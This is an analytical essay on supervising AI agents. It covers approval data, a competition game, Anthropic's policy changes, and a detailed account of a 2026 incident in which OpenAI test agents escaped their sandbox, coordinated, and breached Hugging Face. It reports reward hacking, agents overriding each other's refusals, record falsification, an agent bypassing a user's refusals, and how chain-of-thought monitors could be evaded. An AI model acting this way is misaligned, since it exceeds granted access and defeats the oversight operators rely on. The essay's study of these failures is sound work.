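The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects organisations to restrict agents much as they restrict employees. He argued this in mid-2025 in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, partly in response to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers. They had warned that companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on human checks "or risk being outcompeted".

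Lee had felt some of that pressure while testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It kept asking permission to run commands that Lee often didn't understand, and Lee soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. This seemed safe enough because Claude Code could reach only the files in one folder. Some other agents work in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer that the user can delete if something goes wrong. Lee thinks least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to people. An employee does many jobs and needs broad access, but a company can start a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires.

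The agent's work then goes through the checks that software companies already use for human programmers. The companies run automatic tests, ask a colleague to review the change, release it to perhaps 1% of users, and restore the old version if something breaks. Lee sees the same routine of proposing, reviewing and executing in other serious decisions. If an agent draws up a factory blueprint in five minutes, the factory will still take months to build, so a week of review adds little to the total time. Review is also useful however clever the agent is, because an executive may know things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier sometimes ships faulty parts.

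Readers objected that checking everything removes the benefit of using an agent. One commenter on Understanding AI wrote that people who can't follow an AI's plan have to choose between "blind trust" and losing the plan's benefits. Another pointed out that nobody wants a bodyguard who waits for approval. Lee conceded that armies will let drones decide when to fire at an assigned target, sometimes with bad results, but expects generals to keep deciding how many drones to send. On blind trust, Lee cited lawyers who filed AI-written briefs without checking them. Some got into serious trouble, and the profession learned to check such briefs.

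Lee's argument is strongest where carrying out a decision takes much longer than reviewing it. Software is a harder case because a change can reach customers minutes after someone approves it, so review may be most of the delay. The lawyers also learned quickly because judges could look up a false citation and knew who had signed the brief.

### How programmers supervise their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from two sources. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also sampled almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, but they couldn't see how those actions fitted together.

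At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval of all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

The median unattended run lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also giving more freedom to models they already had.

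Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. It describes the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust".

Some of that trust may be deserved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Someone who has seen 500 harmless commands has some reason to approve the next one. By the rule of three, though, the rate of harmful commands could still be as high as about one in 170, which is a serious risk if a harmful command could delete a database. The comparison between new and experienced users may also mislead. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with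 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been bolder from the start.

Newer figures suggest that supervision has loosened further. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which used Claude Code records from spring 2026, found that the longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least 94 minutes. In 83% of those runs, people were active no more than 30% of the time. Some agents were only waiting for tests to finish, so a long run is not always a long stretch of independent work.

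Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users were approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. People apparently use their judgement when they see a whole plan, which supports Lee's faith in reviewing proposals, but they approve single commands with little scrutiny.

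Anthropic also tested how much protection those single approvals gave. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, so real users may do somewhat better. An automatic check that uses an AI model to judge each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

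In August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default for individual and team subscribers. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users now approve far fewer actions, but the number of approvals is a poor measure of control. Human approval stopped only one dangerous command in seven, so replacing it may well have made the product safer.

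The evidence for the automatic check comes mostly from Anthropic, which sells it. Anthropic found serious harm that users hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the check, but it looked only at sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with examples built to defeat it, and 7% still got through after Anthropic improved it. The developer Simon Willison would like to believe the results but wants more independent confirmation. Willison (2026) describes an attack that might still work, in which a malicious software package tells the agent to download a second package that steals data.

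For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read any of it. The researchers warn that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. Refusing doesn't always stop the agent. After another interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by a different route.

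High stakes don't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), perhaps because they used agents more, although the gap remained after the researchers controlled for use. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. The data are self-reported, but they count against Lee's expectation that organisations with the most to lose will monitor agents most closely.

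The later stage of review has gaps too. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written changes that established software projects accepted in May and June 2026 and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The sample is small, and the person who started the agent may have read the change without recording a review.

People have loosened their supervision of coding agents, but it is much less certain that competition is the reason. Wu and colleagues found that developers who approved code they didn't fully understand also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The correlation was weak, at 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it can't show which caused which. Developers do seem to gain from looser supervision. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic check produce about 25% more code changes, though the most productive teams may have been the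 first to adopt it.

### A game between two firms

A simple game shows how competition could lead firms to drop limits they would all prefer to keep. Two firms sell appointment software to dentists, and both use coding agents. Each must decide whether a programmer has to approve what its agents do to the live system. The numbers below are illustrative yearly profits for one firm, and c is the accident costs it can expect to bear if it drops approval.

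| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 10 | 5 |
| Firm drops approval | 14 − c | 8 − c |

A firm that stops requiring approval while its rival still requires it releases new features sooner and wins customers. If both stop, neither gets ahead, and the faster competition leaves both with less profit than before.

Suppose c is 2. If the rival keeps approval, a firm earns 12 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops approval, the firm earns 6 by dropping it too and 5 by keeping it. A firm therefore earns more by dropping approval whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept it. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that went back to approvals by itself would earn only 5.

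If c is 5, a firm that drops approval earns 9 against a careful rival and 3 against a careless one. A firm that keeps it earns 10 and 5, so both firms keep it. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns more by dropping approval if c is below 3 and by keeping it if c is above 4. Between those values, each firm does better by doing the opposite of its rival. At 3.5, for example, dropping approval earns 10.5 rather than 10 against a careful rival, but 4.5 rather than 5 against a careless one. One firm is then likely to be careless, and the careful one earns 5.

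A firm's cost from dropping approval can be much smaller than the harm the firm causes. Suppose dropping approval creates a 1% chance each year of wiping the dentists' records, which would do 500 units of damage. The expected harm is 5 units a year. If the dentists have to absorb 60% of it, the firm's cost, c, is only 2, and both firms drop approval. A law that made the firms pay for all the harm would raise c to 5, and both would keep approval. Their profits would rise from 6 to 10 because each could count on the law to restrain the other.

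Insurance has the same effect only if the insurer charges more when a firm stops requiring approval. A policy that costs the same either way would pay for the accidents and bring c close to zero. The new clauses that let American insurers exclude harm from generative AI could make firms more cautious, since uninsured firms pay for their own accidents. But a firm that would go bankrupt long before it had paid 500 units would lose less than calculated, and the EU's new product liability rules wouldn't cover a dental practice's lost income.

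Nobody can determine the real value of c from the public record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, losing or leaking files. The reports provide plenty of evidence that accidents happen, but nobody can use a collection of complaints to estimate their frequency or average harm.

Lee argues, in effect, that firms have a better option than those in the table. If a sandbox and automatic tests let a careful firm work almost as fast as a careless one, a firm gains very little by dropping every limit, and even a small accident cost is enough to deter it. This is plausible for agents that write code, but less so for agents that repair a live system or deal with customers, because they can't do their work inside a sandbox.

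### Markets, regulators and robotaxis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that ordinary incentives could do far more damage than this. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Replacing some of those people with AI may be sensible each time, but it gives the institution a little less reason to care what people want. For instance, a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies could more easily ignore its voters.

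This would also weaken the remedy for the two software firms. Liability law can raise the cost of carelessness only if lawmakers still answer to the people who get hurt.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Accidents can interrupt that progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example of markets punishing poor control is the robotaxi company Cruise, which failed while its more cautious rival Waymo succeeded.

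In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and by spring 2025 was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

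Carelessness clearly hurt Cruise badly, but California's regulator imposed the decisive penalty before passengers had much chance to react. In the terms of the game, the regulator made c very large. It could act within weeks because a woman had been injured in the street, the car had recorded what happened, and the company needed a permit to operate. General Motors later cited cost and growing competition as its reasons for leaving, so Waymo's success probably mattered too.

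A firm that uses coding agents needs no permit, and some of the agents' mistakes are much harder to see. If an agent leaves a security flaw in software for dentists, years may pass before anyone finds it, and by then perhaps nobody will know that a programmer approved the change without reading it.

### The least cautious

Customers sometimes forgive even a public failure. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. AI Futures Project observes that xAI, which makes Grok, took it down only briefly and that millions of people kept relying on it for facts. That same month the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies, including xAI.

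AI Futures Project uses the episode to support its claim that the least cautious adopters set the pace. Under competition, this is true only if carelessness gives firms enough of an advantage that others copy it, and there is little sign that rivals wanted to copy Grok's update. Accidents can happen without any copying, since one firm with an unsupervised agent can leak its customers' data however careful its competitors are. The same applies within a firm. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. A company's risk of an accident may therefore depend more on the programmer who gives agents the most freedom than on any policy about risky tasks.

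Anthropic provides the clearest case of a company loosening a limit because of its rivals, though the case concerns the development of models, not permissions for agents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out safeguards for increasingly capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

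The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes an argument much like the game. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened. It therefore gave up the promise in anticipation of the pressure, before finding out how much a pause would set it back.

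Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards without government help. These are real difficulties, and a promise that a company can't keep is of little use. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing to make its models safer, and it now publishes regular reports on their risks. But agreeing to consider a pause leaves a company much more freedom than promising to pause.

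The remaining promise depends on other companies. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also says it will do so if it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one have contained the risk of catastrophe, and it has not yet matched them. The first condition looks hard to meet while models from Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead on Epoch AI's index. The second requires developers to know a lot about each other's safety work, yet Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October study to keep it from competitors.

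## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Developers sometimes loosen an agent's limits to measure how much harm it could do. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents with reduced safeguards when, without being told to, they left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The breach was a loss-of-control incident, meaning that an AI system acted outside the limits its operator had set and the operator did not stop it at once. Both companies published accounts of it, and outside researchers read many of the agents' records, so there is enough evidence to judge how well ordinary governance worked.

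### From the first warning to the August reports

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

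On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The managers who handled the outage did not know that agents had been using the service as a message board. Their team fixed some security problems, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The main attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion, and the company had cut the agents off by 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company had told law enforcement but still didn't know which model had powered the attack.

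OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Staff began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI publicly accepted that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI and three outside researchers published separate reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people previously thought only one or two agents were involved.

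The known harm was modest. The agents read a limited set of Hugging Face's internal data, took several credentials and ran code on dozens of its servers. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models its customers download, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services.

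Other cases soon came to light, and a fault peculiar to OpenAI can't explain all of them, because some involved Anthropic's and Google's models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, and tried to upload malicious software to it. The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own cyber tests, where, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to manipulate people. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* adds that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems during tests, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May.

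### The breach against the five conditions

OpenAI took responsibility for its agents by identifying itself and writing that the incident "should never have occurred", which was in substance an apology. The public learned who was responsible only because OpenAI traced the activity and disclosed it. Hugging Face had considered it equally possible that the attacker was running an open model on private computers, in which case there might have been nobody to find. OpenAI also volunteered much of the later detail, and Platformer points out that American law did not require it to publish so much.

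Being answerable also means paying for damage, but the law on liability is unsettled. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause or only for harm they could have prevented with reasonable care. OpenAI would have a weak defence even under the more lenient rule, since its staff had seen warning signs seven weeks before the breach.

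OpenAI had tried to separate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they overcame both barriers, partly by finding previously unknown flaws. They then got past Hugging Face's barriers. Nobody had granted them any of this access. The hypothetical travel agent that paid with the employer's card did the same thing on a small scale. The breach is therefore a real example of the strongest objection to relying on permissions.

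As for visibility, Hugging Face noticed the breach within about two days, but OpenAI took much longer. OpenAI's alarm came 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access and six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The agents' activity had been conspicuous, since they had crashed a server. Some people at OpenAI had the evidence, but those who needed it did not.

Researchers had anticipated this kind of behaviour in general terms, but apparently not the form it took. The Decoder reports that METR had recently documented dozens of incidents in which agents at the major AI companies clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. In February, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, set out five warning levels for such behaviour. IST later placed the July incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents outside the laboratory. *Fully Autonomous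 AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by Hugging Face's own researchers, argued that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. But nobody seems to have predicted that hundreds of separate test runs would combine into one attack, and a regulator who tested a single agent and multiplied the result by 700 would have missed this.

People eventually stopped the agents. Hugging Face closed its systems to them, and OpenAI shut down the tests, then deactivated and encrypted the research model. That last step worked because OpenAI had never released the model. The earlier attempt in July failed because the team cleared the message board without understanding what it was. Luck may have helped too. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators METR identified, ended together early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why.

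The limits failed completely, OpenAI was slow to notice, and the other three conditions were only partly met. But these failures mostly had different causes, which makes them less worrying than if they had shared one. The agents were skilled enough to get past the limits, while OpenAI was slow to notice because it had not switched on the right monitoring and a warning did not reach more senior staff.

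In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control away by arranging things so that nobody can refuse. By McKee's definition, people are in control only if they can notice that something is seriously wrong, object to it, halt the system and undo what it did, and would face consequences for failing to act. The team that saw the first signs in May could notice a problem but apparently did not get the tests stopped. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

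### A warning about alignment

Many AI safety researchers regard the breach as a failure of alignment. A line quoted in a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI that pursues success at its task by means nobody planned. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Impossible tasks seem to have triggered the breach. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. The agents rarely gave up. In July, Dillingham's *Control Failure* explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answer key. METR later found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already worked out the answers by cheating, but their messages show that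 they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The best evidence for the alignment reading is that the agents often acknowledged the problem in their chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that modern models write out before they act. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then concluded "Yet goal solution." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Their training had evidently taught them something about what was off limits but had not made them respect those limits.

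A few agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Not all refusals lasted. Another agent stopped because its task did not cover Hugging Face. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation and continued. Neither had any authority to approve an attack, which should trouble a company that relies on agents to check one another.

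OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. Its researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that the training process had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common as the run went on. They believe agents began leaving messages for one another because OpenAI had taught models to cooperate on other tasks. OpenAI is now trying to train models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

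The alignment camp predicted this type of behaviour well. Researchers had described reward hacking for a decade, and Chai and Railton had written about agents that divert resources and act deceptively in pursuit of harmless goals. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". This claim, the camp's most pessimistic, remains untested, because the agents in the July breach were not much smarter than OpenAI's security staff, who could have supervised them but mostly weren't monitoring them.

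The evidence on deception is also mixed. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use these records as air accident investigators use flight recorders. But every false entry METR found was a small and obvious experiment, and wherever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they hoped to fool the scoring program, not people. METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

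METR's findings have other limits. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, which left out the attack on its own infrastructure, and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators spent six days on the premises and could not run the main model themselves. They had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. METR says it caught the model making mistakes and describing other agents too charitably, and that it might not have noticed if the model had lied. Even so, few industries have let outsiders investigate so early, and METR's main findings agree with OpenAI's account.

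### The safeguards OpenAI left off

OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented the breach. Customers use its models inside software that gives the models standing instructions, reviews risky actions and filters dangerous requests. OpenAI did not apply these protections to the evaluations. It had also built monitors that check a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, and used them on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations.

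After the breach, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software used in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, with hindsight. The hundredfold reduction is also hard to apply to a large group of agents that share discoveries. If 700 agents had each decided independently whether to attack, a hundredfold cut would have left about seven. But the agents were not independent, because one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others in a few hours. Seven agents might have found nothing and given up, or one might have found a way in and recruited the rest of the 700. An early alert helps only if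 people respond by stopping the test. On 5 July the security team already knew something was wrong, and testing restarted within days.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards. To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to switch off the filter that makes it refuse. But OpenAI could have kept the monitors, because a monitor that only reads what the model writes doesn't distort the measurement. Stronger containment wouldn't distort it either. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

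For a few days, safety filters restrained Hugging Face's defenders but not the agents attacking it. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the commercial AI models it first used refused, because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for open release as a form of resilience.

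The breach happened during a test, but most of the rules in earlier sections apply when a company sells a product or puts it to use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale, and 95% of them ran on a model that no customer would ever have used. A rule that covered only released models would therefore not have applied to this test. In aviation, a prototype aircraft needs official permission even for a test flight, and the permission can restrict where it flies and who is on board. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to run a test and under what restrictions.

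### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle ground

Security professionals mostly thought that OpenAI had been negligent in failing to take basic precautions, and that the agents had reached no new milestone in hacking. In an essay published on 14 September, Kapoor and Narayanan tried to reconcile this view with that of the AI safety researchers.

They start from the claim that alignment alone can't prevent such incidents. They argue that known methods of control would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI did not use them adequately. They agree with the security professionals on this point, but they don't think it is enough for companies to apply 30-year-old security methods to a new kind of software. They argue that more capable agents will defeat today's controls unless people invest in better ones.

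They therefore want money and effort to go into research on controlling more capable agents, practical tools based on methods researchers already understand, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They think an extra pound spent on control would do more good than one spent on alignment. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also propose standards for how AI companies govern themselves, partly to slow the most reckless work.

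The two camps still disagree about how much a rogue agent matters in itself. Kapoor and Narayanan think many safety researchers treat any such agent as a potential catastrophe because they assume an endless list of things it might do. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to name particular dangers and prepare for each. Hacking is urgent because agents can do it from start to finish without human help, and it may soon favour attackers over defenders. Biological and military risks need their own defences.

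The advantage of this approach is that a government can act on it immediately. Hugging Face can fix a flaw and improve its alarms without settling what an agent's goals are. The disadvantage is that somebody has to anticipate each danger. Few people would have listed test runs cooperating to study their evaluator as a risk, although better isolation would have helped against it anyway.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that in their 2025 essay they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The last error affects a central part of their original argument, which relied on commercial self-interest to make companies use the controls they had. OpenAI had suitable controls and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment,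 but it still left the controls off. The breach was expensive for OpenAI, which paused some training, moved staff to safety work and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. But those costs came afterwards, and a company in a hurry can easily underestimate them.

They also claim to have correctly predicted that dangerous behaviour would develop gradually and that people would notice it while it was still fairly harmless. In July the agents did little serious damage and were bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair point, but agents that hide badly are the ones people catch, so the known incidents can't show how many others went unseen. Even clumsy agents are noticed only if somebody is looking, and these went on for weeks at a company full of AI experts.

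The dispute between control and alignment may be narrower than it seems, because OpenAI's most promising control is a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. The monitor works only while models write down their plans honestly and in words people can follow. AI safety researchers fear that agents will learn to reason covertly, which would make the monitor fail however carefully a company installs it. Whether agents learn to do this depends largely on how developers train them, so even a company that cares only about outside control has good reason to care about training.

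### Do the agents have intentions?

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two reports as a story about three secret "civilizations" of AI agents, each rising from the ruins of the last. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) highlighted his phrases "brave comrades" and "kamikaze watchers". The story spread widely and annoyed many people.

Gary Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints and agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth's objections to describing the agents in human terms. Seth insists that agents do not feel excitement, want anything or experience time, and that they can't die because they were never alive. He says they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He thinks such language distracts people from OpenAI's poor containment, leads them to misunderstand why the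 agents acted as they did, and encourages them to demand rights for software.

Other critics focused on blame. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo, advised people to "follow the money", since competing laboratories have strong reasons to neglect security. That fits the evidence on delegation creep, though nobody has shown that competition caused this lapse. In an article from VUB, a university in Brussels, Professor Ann Dooms argues that the agents simply exploited a bad scoring system, and that talk of their intentions shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the wider debate, arguing that both fearful and utopian language distort people's understanding and misdirect regulation.

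The sceptics are probably right to object to the word "civilizations", which suggests a shared culture and a common purpose. The agents ignored requests, got in each other's way and sometimes broke their own runs. There is also no good evidence that any of them suffered.

But Seth also denies that agents assume things or work things out, which goes too far. Many agents already had answers that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted. Water stops when it reaches the bottom of a slope, but these agents kept going for days because they had read about a check that OpenAI wasn't running. Someone could have predicted their behaviour correctly from what they mistakenly expected, but not from the real scoring rule. This is hard to explain without something that works like a belief, whether or not the agents experience anything.

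The blogger Sean Goedecke makes the general case for treating AI as having intentions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance", which people take towards something because it helps them make sense of what it does. People also treat bees and companies this way, and List's argument about firms that seek profit relies on much the same idea. Goedecke is surprised by how well AI's behaviour has matched the expectation that it will act a bit like a clever person. Rao suggests a position in between, in which an agent's talk of serving "the collective" might help to produce its behaviour and still be a false explanation of it.

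A purely mechanical description can also mislead people. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport (2026) explained that a "swarm" of agents is a way of managing prompts, in which one program splits a job into parts and hands them out. Most commercial swarms work this way. On 1 September Newport added a correction, because METR's details implied that OpenAI had started many hundreds of separate runs. The original explanation assumed that people had designed the coordination, but the failure was that the agents coordinated without anyone planning it.

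The sceptics made few predictions about events like the breach. In January, Seth (2026) argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and that even AI that only seems conscious is a bad idea. Seth anticipated the public's reaction to the agents' messages rather well, but the argument gave OpenAI no reason to expect the attack or to rule it out, because software can break into a company whether or not it is conscious.

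Explaining an agent's behaviour by its motives need not excuse the company responsible for it. If a dog bites a postman, people can say that the dog was frightened or wanted to protect the house, and a court can still make its owner pay. The explanation may even strengthen the case against the owner, because an owner who knew the dog was frightened of strangers should have kept the gate shut. OpenAI had known since late May that its agents were communicating without permission, and it restarted the tests in July.

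## Government responses to the agent incidents of 2026

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a way to judge whether a government is treating AI as a normal technology. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI was changing jobs slowly but thought its dangers were abnormal. Thompson argued that AI can develop harmful abilities its developers don't expect, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation that stops companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

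Thompson didn't define "extraordinary intervention," so Narayanan and Kapoor did. Such an intervention restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or relies on emergency powers and executive orders instead of normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for example, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making instructions online. The draft had the first two features because it would have punished people who had nothing to do with any bombing. It lacked the third because it went through Congress, which eventually narrowed it to people who knowingly helped with a crime.

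Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because they doubt that restrictions on AI can last. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. If holding back a model gains only a few months, they want governments to use the time to help hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their own systems. They point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have far outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had an advantage because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

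They admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies and companies to work together, which the US government does badly, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a company. They therefore warn that governments that neglect resilience will eventually have to take extraordinary measures.

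### Access before release

The US government responded within weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order that month also called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require licensing, but Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. For instance, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

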